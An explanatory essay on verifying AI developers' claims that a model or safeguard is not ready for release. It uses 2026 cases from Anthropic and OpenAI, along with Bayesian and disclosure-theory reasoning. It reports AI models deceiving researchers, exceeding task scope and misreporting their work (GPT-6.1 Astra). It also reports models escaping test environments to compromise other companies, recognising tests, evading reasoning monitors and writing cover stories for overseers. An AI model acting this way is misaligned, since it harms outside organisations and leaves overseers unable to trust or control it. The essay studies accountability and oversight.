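# Checking an AI developer's claim that a system is not yet ready

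## What does a developer claim when it says a system is not ready?

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before releasing it, and sometimes they announce after testing that the model, or a protection around it, is not ready. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

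A not-ready claim is a developer's statement that a model or safeguard does not yet meet the standard for release, further training, internal use or outside testing. A safeguard here means any measure against harm, whether inside the model or around it. People outside the company have to decide how far to believe the claim, usually with only the company's word to go on. The claim may be sincere, convenient for the developer, or both.

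### Four assertions in one sentence

Amodei made four claims at once: the classifiers fall short (the condition); Anthropic is holding the models back because of that shortfall and not for another reason (the reason); it really is holding them back (the conduct); and people are working to improve the classifiers, which requires the time the company is taking (the progress).

Any of these can be false while the other three are true. Suppose somebody mislabelled the test conversations, and the classifiers were good enough all along. Anthropic would be wrong about the condition, but it would still be holding models back for the reason it gave and working in earnest to fix a fault that did not exist. Or suppose the classifiers do fall short, but the company would have waited anyway because it lacked the computing power to serve customers or wanted to launch after a rival. Then only the reason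 is false, and inspecting the classifiers would not reveal that.

Claims about a developer's conduct are hard to check because they depend on small qualifiers. Amodei wrote of *general* release, which would still allow release to selected customers, and in the same passage of a delay to *full* internal deployment, which would still allow some use by staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* pointed out that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its top lines, Mythos and Fable. Those releases do not contradict Amodei, who spoke of pushing back "some model launches" and did not say in that passage which ones. An outsider who sees a new Claude model on sale therefore learns almost nothing about whether the pause is real.

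The claim of progress can also be false on its own, because the repair may have stalled or the engineers may have finished it a month ago. Developers tend to support this claim with evidence of effort. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur lists more than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects and over 18,000 internal security issues fixed. Both numbers are large, but neither shows how much work remains.

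### What is unready, and what has to wait

The classifiers are a safeguard, and the developer is holding back a release until they are ready. Other not-ready claims are about something other than a safeguard, or delay a step other than release. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the behaviour of the model itself, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Developers sometimes pause training instead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. In the November essay, Amodei also put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a future model. Because that model did not yet exist, the company could hardly point to a defect in it. The shortfall was in the company's own work on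 security and alignment, which is the effort to make a model behave as people intend.

A test environment can be unready too. KTVU reports that when Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test, Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet. A developer that halts its tests after such an event is saying that the test environment is not secure, and the model may be no more dangerous than previously thought. The remaining claim, that it is too early for outsiders to test the system, is the most awkward because it excludes the people who could check it.

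In every variant the developer measures something against a standard, and the standard matters as much as what is measured. A classifier can miss dangerous conversations or flag harmless ones. A developer can reduce one kind of mistake by moving the score at which the classifier raises a flag, but this increases the other kind, so a usable standard needs at least two numbers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers six weeks before the essay, provides such a pair. It describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it has answered. The method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce ten thousand false alarms.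 Because the method was compared with another classifier, the 78% does not account for harm that both missed.

Whether a safeguard with those figures is ready depends on the developer's standard. A company that requires 75% at that rate of false alarms would call it ready, while one that requires 90% would not. A developer can also change its standard. Amodei tied his to what "more capable models" require, so classifiers that were good enough in the summer could become unready in the autumn without any change to their code. That is not improper, since a stronger model does more damage in the wrong hands. But an outsider who does not know the standard cannot tell whether a system is unready because it failed a test or because the developer raised the standard.

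### Two opposite errors

A developer can say a system is not ready when it is. It might do so to keep outside testers away for another quarter, to disguise an ordinary engineering delay, or to look responsible while a legislature considers a bill. It might also be too cautious. Either way, people go without something useful, and a rival or government that believes the claim may slow down unnecessarily.

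The opposite error is to conceal real unreadiness behind a phrase like "testing continues". Some test is always running, so the phrase is nearly always true, and a developer can use it even after the tests that matter have gone badly. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. This account shows that an alarming test result can go undisclosed for four months. It does not establish when Google understood what had happened, so it does not prove that Google concealed the result for that long.

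These errors call for opposite suspicions. Someone who worries only about reckless companies will never catch the first error, because they will welcome every announced delay. Treating every delay as marketing leads to the second error, dismissing a true warning.

Developers and governments can also disagree openly about readiness. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government ordered restrictions on it within days, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reported. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article on a standoff of this sort between the company and the government, noted Anthropic's complaint that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The article concluded that there was "no neutral way to settle" the dispute.

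### Why outsiders cannot simply look

A developer ordinarily keeps to itself four kinds of fact that would help outsiders check its claim. It guards the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, because a thief could run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Detailed test results may contain prompts that defeat a classifier. The internal standard may exist only in a memo. On schedules, the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* on techtrenches.dev says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts.

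Developers publish system cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but they choose what goes in them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quoted Amodei's admission in an earlier essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Developers sometimes include information that goes against their own interest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but even an excellent classifier can be switched off, and outsiders had to wait for the company to tell them that these had been.

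Some of this secrecy is justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous third-party checks, concedes that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out that developers restrict access on grounds of trade secrets, privacy and security, and that this also makes it easier to overstate how well a system works or how responsibly a company behaves. Outsiders cannot tell from the restriction alone whether it is meant to protect legitimate secrets or to hide overstated claims.

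Economists call the party that wants something done, or reported truthfully, the principal, and the better-informed party that does or reports it the agent. When a mechanic tells a car owner that the brakes will take another week, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. Anything the mechanic knows that the owner cannot observe is hidden information. When a developer says a system is not ready, the developer is the agent, and it has several principals who want different things.

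The public wants dangerous models withheld and useful ones released, so a mistake in either direction hurts it. A regulator wants much the same, but it also needs evidence that will hold up in court, and people are more likely to blame it for a disaster than for a good product that arrived late. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) observed that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly, and that drug companies do not make the final judgment on their own trials. The comparison fits claims that a system is ready better than claims that it is not, because aviation and drug regulation developed to stop manufacturers from selling too early, and a manufacturer that wants to wait seldom has to prove anything to regulators.

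Investors want to know what a delay will cost and whether it hides a technical failure. They do not always take a delay as bad news. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But techtrenches.dev noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused. Rivals want to know whether the pause is real before they consider pausing too. They would also benefit from seeing the schedule and the test results, so the developer has a good reason to withhold from them what it might show to a regulator.

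A developer may be honestly mistaken about the condition of its own system, in either direction, because models have begun to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) cite this finding from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*.

Hard evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot fake, would persuade a sceptical listener. A test log signed by an outside laboratory comes close. A sentence in an essay does not, because a company could write it just as easily if it were false. When a developer offers only an assertion, the listener can only weigh the developer's motives, unless hard evidence could exist, in which case the listener should also ask why the developer has not produced it.

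### How much of what developers publish can outsiders check?

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. The six-field rubric measured whether a reader could validate each claim from the material released with it. About 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer didn't fully describe the test procedure, or readers lacked access to the setting in which the developer had run the test.

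The figure measures whether readers can check a claim, not whether the developer is honest, so passing or failing the rubric doesn't show whether a claim is true. The study is also small, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random draw from everything that developers publish, the margin of error would run from roughly 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share its faults, which widens the margin further. A single author devised the rubric, and a second reader might disagree about which wordings are "ambiguous". The study supports the conclusion that most claims in a varied sample gave readers too little to check, but not a ranking of developers or the exact figure of 21%.

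A second audit reached a similar result with a different measure. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face and from reports of the HELM benchmark. It found 38.1% of all the claims well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern they call an evidential inversion, in which readers get less material to reproduce a claim about a frontier model when the stakes are higher. Theirs is a position paper, and its reproducibility grades are largely their own assessment, but both audits are consistent with the pattern.

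All three works deal mainly with model performance or reassurance that a model is safe enough. A claim that a system is not ready is the opposite kind of claim, and readers may well scrutinize it less because caution sounds harmless. Yet Amodei's sentence about the classifiers would have each of the faults that Chaudhury found most often. "The standard" is ambiguous, the sentence comes with no test procedure, and outsiders cannot access the classifiers at the settings that Anthropic tested.

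Holz made the broader case in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026. He argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from unreleased models and containment experiments stay inside the companies. His example was a series of incidents that summer in which research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations. He credited the companies with reporting the incidents, but held that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. He somewhat overstates the difficulty of discovery. KTVU reports that Hugging Face, one of the victims, detected the intrusion into its own systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so the damage was visible from outside even though the cause was not.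 A model that its developer withholds is harder to check than Holz's examples, because it has no victims and leaves no trace in anyone else's logs.

The idea of checking such statements goes back to Brundage, Avin and colleagues. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), they defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

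Anthropic could bring its own sentence closer to that definition. It could state that a given version of the classifier catches less than a specified share of a sealed test set at a specified rate of false alarms. It could also commit to serving no outside customers with named models until that share passes a specified threshold, and to publishing the score every two weeks. An outsider with the right access could then show whether the company's claims about the condition, its conduct or its progress were false. The reason would still be hard to check, because it concerns what Anthropic would have done if the classifiers had passed. Outsiders might learn something about that later, if the classifiers do pass and Anthropic still doesn't release the models.

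## What could outsiders check in the cases of 2026?

Anthropic had made a prominent not-ready claim earlier in the year, when it withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that releasing it to everyone would be dangerous. It gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. In September, between Anthropic's two announcements, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders could check something in all three cases, but they could not check the developer's reason in any of them.

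Developers were citing danger as a reason to withhold models by 2019, when OpenAI called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI released the full version that November. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2.

### Mythos Preview

Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates for Mythos Preview. Any program that searches code for flaws also reports some that do not exist, and somebody has to sort through them. A model that reports a thousand flaws is much more useful to both attackers and defenders if 900 are real than if only 50 are. The number of reports alone is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

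The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos Preview attack a simulated network, a task with 32 steps. In April the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May the institute repeated the test with a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its training, which succeeded in 6 of 10 runs.

Khlaaf's objection applies less to this kind of test, because an attack either reaches the end of the network or it doesn't. But the institute measured whether the model could take over a network built for the test, not how often the model is wrong when it reports a flaw, which is what Khlaaf had asked.

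Ten runs of each checkpoint are far too few to show that the rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects rapid improvement. If the twenty runs, nine of them successful, were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time (this calculation is Fisher's exact test). Two equally capable checkpoints could therefore easily have produced this gap. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. The institute would have needed roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

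The small number of runs matters less for Anthropic's claim in April, since a single completed attack shows that the model can do it. Even at a success rate of 7%, the bottom of April's range, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once about half the time, assuming that the attempts are independent and that a failed one alerts nobody. But real companies have staff who look for intruders, and they would probably make further attempts harder after a clumsy first one.

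The institute therefore gave outsiders good reason to believe that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack by itself. This supports Anthropic's claim about the condition but doesn't settle it, because whether a model is ready for release also depends on its safeguards. A test of what a model can do provides little evidence of how well those safeguards would stop a stranger from using it for such an attack.

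The test also doesn't show why Anthropic withheld the model. Some critics suspected that the company lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to the public and had described this shortage as a precaution. The model would have completed the same attacks whether Anthropic was worried about it, short of chips, or both. Confirming that a model is dangerous shows that its developer had a good reason to withhold it, but not that this was the actual reason.

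Outsiders can still weigh the two explanations against what Anthropic did. A company short of chips can charge a high price or run a waiting list, and would have no particular need to choose customers by whether they could repair important software. Anthropic's choice of recipients therefore fits the danger explanation somewhat better. But both obstacles may have been real, and either alone may have been enough to stop a general release. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it withheld the model because of the danger, even though it would not have released the model if the danger had been removed. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know how much spare computing power the company had in April and what it would have done with it.

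Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected after Anthropic released the model with safeguards in June. A release with safeguards does not refute a warning about a release without them, but the timing invites suspicion because two months is not long for a grave danger to become manageable. The June release would count against the warning if the safeguards were trivial or if Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard. To find out, outsiders would need the April and June results on the same tests, measured against the same threshold. The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 that month suggest that officials thought June was too early rather than too late.

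Anthropic answers the sceptics by saying that it gave up a lot by delaying. Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei made the argument more generally in the November essay, writing that the company had often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

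The loss was probably real, but a company short of chips would have lost the same lead. thezvi, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes faces circumstances that force its decision in ways that are not obvious. Amodei's dates imply that the delay began about two months before the public heard of it. During those months Anthropic held back a model without making any claim that outsiders could have examined.

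Anthropic's conduct after April is easier to assess. Customers could see that Mythos was not on general sale. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic still kept its promise not to sell the model generally, but the incident shows that a model withheld from the public can reach people the developer never chose. Outsiders know least about Anthropic's progress. They saw a release in June and an update called Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they depend mainly on the company to learn what it repaired in between and whether the repairs needed four months.

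### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model was meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra mainly in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond the scope of its tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a similar *New York Times* report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards.

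OpenAI described the problem more mildly than the newspapers, which called it deception. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. That description could fit a model that knowingly hides what it did or one that writes careless summaries, but only the first is deceptive. OpenAI published neither its tests nor its thresholds. It could have removed the ambiguity by publishing a few examples and some rates: how often the scrapped model exceeded its authority, how often GPT-6 Astra does so on the same tasks, and the highest rate OpenAI would have accepted.

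The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published responses from several independent scientists the next day in its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision, but said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He took the terms to mean that asking a model to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do whatever might help. He also wanted some way to determine how companies make such decisions, and independent oversight of them.

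Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would want the maker to sell. The comparison supports withholding a model with a known fault, but a regulator can check a car's stopping distance against a published limit, and outsiders had no equivalent check for the model. Baronchelli said that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He added that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group will behave, since the size of the group can change the outcome. If OpenAI had tested the model one copy at a time, even its full results might have understated the danger.

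Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step. He was less impressed by talk of slowing down, which he thought had so far been followed by less change rather than more, and he wanted governments to set enforceable limits. None of the three disputed that the model had failed OpenAI's tests, but none had seen the tests. Their support for a policy of stopping releases that fail does not independently confirm that this one did.

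OpenAI's reason is difficult to check because the safety problem was also a commercial one. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to work unsupervised, and customers will soon stop paying for an agent that opens accounts without permission or misreports what it has done. OpenAI might have shelved it purely to protect its product. The company may also have lost fairly little by cancelling, since, as Gangwar notes, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. The safety explanation may still be true, but a sceptic and a believer would both have expected OpenAI to cancel.

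Accounts from inside the companies give some loose support to the claim about the condition. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two developers. They said that the most advanced unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. So many sources are hard to dismiss, but they are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. They were also describing a class of models, so their accounts don't establish how GPT-6.1 Astra scored.

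On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg reported that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access. The published test results do not show that OpenAI found a fault, held the model back and returned with a better one, as the release might suggest.

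OpenAI's system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests and risks, compares GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which OpenAI says that the new model performed similarly to the earlier one on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model therefore did somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting, which was one of the two grounds on which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1.

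This need not be inconsistent. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than either, in which case GPT-6.2 is a real improvement on it but still slightly below the old level. Or GPT-6.1 may have been about as good as GPT-6.2, in which case OpenAI changed its standard between September and November, or had another reason for the cancellation. A table of all three models' scores on the same tests would help a lot in deciding between these possibilities.

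However, such a table would have become harder to interpret. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the problem, and he asked for evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. thezvi is more pessimistic. He thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. He may be right, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

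Customers can confirm that OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale, but they cannot tell whether the company used it internally.

### Three claims on 30 November

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November contained three separate claims, which several press reports conflated. Anthropic said it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It also said it had limited the internal use of one frontier model, which Amodei did not name in that passage, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

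CyberScoop applied the six-week delay to the public release and the limits on staff use, as if a finished model were waiting for its safeguards until January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* opened by saying that the company had postponed the release of its next generation of models to January, though its last paragraph correctly described pretraining as the first stage of development. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguished the pretraining delay from the release pause. The distinction affects what would count as a broken promise. Someone who had read only a report that merged the two might accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it released an existing model in December, or suspect a further delay if no new model appeared in January. Neither conclusion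 would follow, because the release pause has no date and a model that begins pretraining in January cannot be on sale the same month.

The pretraining claim is that Anthropic's own security and alignment work fell short. In a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it met at the time, so the delay began with a change of standard. He also denied that the cause was an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported this denial and his description of the delay as proactive, but Amodei is the only source for either.

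The stated reason makes technical sense. A developer saves checkpoints throughout pretraining, and a thief who copied a late one would get most of the benefit of the training, so security has to be improved before training starts. The training data also has to be improved beforehand, because it is hard to change once the model has learned from it. Mathur reports work on both, with highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and improvements to the pretraining data that are meant to make the model better aligned. But a company inventing an excuse would also choose one that made sense, so plausibility doesn't show that the reason is true.

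As Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the delay was. A move from 30 November to 1 January would be less than five weeks, while one from 1 November to 31 January would be thirteen. Amodei's figure of "at least six weeks" narrows that range only for people who already trust him.

Anthropic had already mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, so it did not invent the delay for the essay. A spokesperson also referred to it in Mills's article of 24 November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something but objects that the company still controls the dates.

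The same blog suggests a publicity motive, because Anthropic's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event. The essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus between the two and listed on 19 November. With events this frequent, almost any warning would fall close to one. The blog says it cannot prove that anyone timed the warnings deliberately.

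A commenter called Archimedes proposed a more specific rival explanation under StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong. Developers do not pretrain continuously. After pretraining, they spend weeks or months on post-training, which refines the model's behaviour and skills and also takes a great deal of computing power. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and be about to spend six weeks refining it. The "pause" would then be a gap in pretraining that was already scheduled, and the company's computers would be just as busy during it.

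Jacob Young, another commenter, answered that if Anthropic were using the announcement to cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That would be a good answer if the company were secretly pretraining the new model, because the engineers running the job would know. It is weaker against Archimedes's explanation, in which pretraining does begin in January and only the stated reason is false. Most employees would see a schedule and some security work, and few would know whether the security work had determined the schedule. A commenter called Afterimage argued that faking a pause now would lose trust for very little gain. That makes an outright lie less likely, but a company risks much less by describing a convenient gap in flattering terms.

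RogerDearnaley, also in that discussion, defended Anthropic by pointing to other sacrifices it had made, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. He then suggested that the company was less worried than before about Chinese rivals catching up, and that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. He meant this to explain why a sensible company would slow down at this moment. If he is right, the six-week pause also set Anthropic back less than it appears to, because its nearest rival had slowed too. Business Today adds that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Some of what the company learns from it will presumably go into the model it starts in January, so it may lose less than six weeks overall.

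No likely event in January would contradict the pretraining claim. Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. The company can therefore say that the work succeeded if training starts in January, or that its standard was demanding if training does not start then.

The release pause is easier to observe, because a general release is public. If Anthropic released a new frontier model to the public next week without mentioning its classifiers, outsiders could reasonably ask whether it had kept its word. They could not be sure, since Amodei did not say what counts as a new frontier model or when the pause began. Anthropic also has not published any score that the classifiers failed to reach.

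Outsiders can check least about the limits on internal use. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model". The past tense leaves open whether the limits still apply. He did not say how many employees had kept access or what they could use the model for. Customers can't observe internal use, and rivals and reporters know only what employees tell them. But this may be the most important of the three claims for safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and her sources described models that were hard to control inside the company before any customer had used them. Some people at the developers were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the developers did so, every later claim that a frontier model was not ready would also be about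 internal use, and outsiders would have no public release to watch for.

Some outsiders may have seen more, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access that it describes as close to an employee's. However, thezvi says that developers have not delivered the full access they promised. METR's published review, which WPXI summarises, examined how fast Anthropic is improving its models and found that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. This is useful background to Anthropic's statement that it is slowing down, but the review does not confirm any of the three claims, and the period it covers ended on 29 October, a month before the essay.

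The table sets each case against the four parts of a not-ready claim. "Unchecked" means that outsiders have little beyond the developer's word.

| Case | Condition | Reason | Conduct | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, withheld in April | Partly checked: the AI Security Institute confirmed an ability to attack networks, but not the state of the safeguards | Unchecked: a shortage of computing power would fit too | Partly checked: no general sale before June, but an unauthorised group gained access | Mostly unchecked: a guarded release followed in June |
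| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | Unchecked: OpenAI published no tests or thresholds | Unchecked: the same faults would have made a poor product | Partly checked: the model never went on sale, but internal use is unknown | Unchecked: OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 |
| Pretraining moved from November to January | Unchecked: Anthropic raised its own standard and did not publish it | Unchecked: an ordinary gap between training runs would fit too | Mostly unchecked: the prospectus mentioned a delay earlier, but no outsider saw the original date | Unchecked: Anthropic reported effort, not the distance left |
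| General release paused until classifiers improve | Unchecked: no published score | Unchecked | Partly checked: new releases are visible, but "frontier" is undefined | Unchecked |
| Internal use of one model limited | Unchecked: unnamed employees describe similar problems in other models | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

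## What can be inferred from an unproven claim?

An outsider who has only a developer's word can still ask how often a developer would say the same thing if it were untrue. The outsider can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer is holding back a model, and an outsider who hasn't heard the developer's explanation puts the chance of a real safety cause at 60%. Suppose also that developers with a real safety cause always cite it, while those with another cause, such as a shortage of chips, cite safety 75% of the time because it sounds better. Out of 100 such holds, developers would cite safety in the 60 that have a real safety cause and in 30 of the other 40. Hearing the safety explanation should therefore raise the outsider's estimate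 only from 60% to 67% (60 out of 90).

Suppose an outside laboratory now tests the model, and such tests find a serious fault in 90% of the genuine holds and 20% of the others. The laboratory would find a fault in 54 of the 60 genuine holds and 6 of the other 30. Of the 60 cases with a fault, 54 are genuine, so finding a fault raises the chance that the hold is genuine to 90%. If the laboratory finds nothing, the chance drops to 20%. The test alone would have taken the outsider from 60% to 87%, so the developer's statement added about three points to the final figure.

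The statement is weak evidence because of the 75% chance that a developer with another cause would also cite safety. If such developers always cited safety, the statement would be no evidence at all, and if they did so only a quarter of the time, it would raise the chance to 86%, almost as much as the test does. The statement's strength therefore depends heavily on what would stop a developer from citing safety falsely. Repetition adds very little, since a company that would give a false reason in an essay would presumably give it again in an interview.

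The test is strong because it assumes that a model waiting for chips has only a 20% chance of failing, which may be too low. A laboratory examines the system's condition, but the outsider wants to know the developer's reason for holding it back. If most new frontier models have some serious fault, a model that is waiting for chips will usually fail the test too. If that chance is 80% instead of 20%, finding a fault raises the outsider's confidence in the claim only from 67% to 69%. For the same reason, the UK AI Security Institute's attack tests provided little evidence about why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

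### When silence counts as bad news

Listeners can also learn from what a developer leaves out, if they know it had evidence it could have shared. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and he may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said at least seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples does best by stating the number.

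Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses student grades to illustrate what economists call unravelling, in which one group after another finds a reason to stop staying silent. In the example, grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, which gives students between 2.45 and 2.9 the same reason to reveal theirs. This continues until nobody above 2.0 gains by staying silent.

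In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that any missing fact is a bad one, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

If this worked for AI developers, outsiders would hardly need inspectors. But it rests on several assumptions:

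- The seller cannot lie, because buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost.
- Making a precise statement costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers think about why the seller might keep quiet, and don't simply take silence at face value.
- The seller always gains when buyers think better of the product.

In Milgrom's basic version, buyers can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman also assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, but only to make the seller as tempted as possible to hide something.

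Several of these assumptions fail for a not-ready claim. Outsiders need resources to check a classifier's score, and publishing the prompts behind it could help attackers. Some listeners do take silence at face value. The last assumption also fails. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which the informed party never gains by revealing everything. For instance, if a buyer proves exactly how much she would pay, the seller will charge her that much. Similarly, if a developer told a regulator exactly how long it could tolerate waiting, the regulator might make it wait that long.

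It also matters what the developer wants people to believe. Grossman's seller wants his product to look good, as does a developer that hopes to launch soon. A developer that says its classifiers fall short wants people to believe that they do, and a failing score is its best evidence. But a failing score could also alarm customers and encourage attackers if the same classifiers guard models already on sale. It would therefore be too harsh to apply Grossman's reasoning strictly and conclude from Anthropic's silence about the score that its classifiers had passed or narrowly failed. Still, the need to protect successful prompts doesn't excuse withholding a bare percentage, which would help an attacker much less than a list of those prompts.

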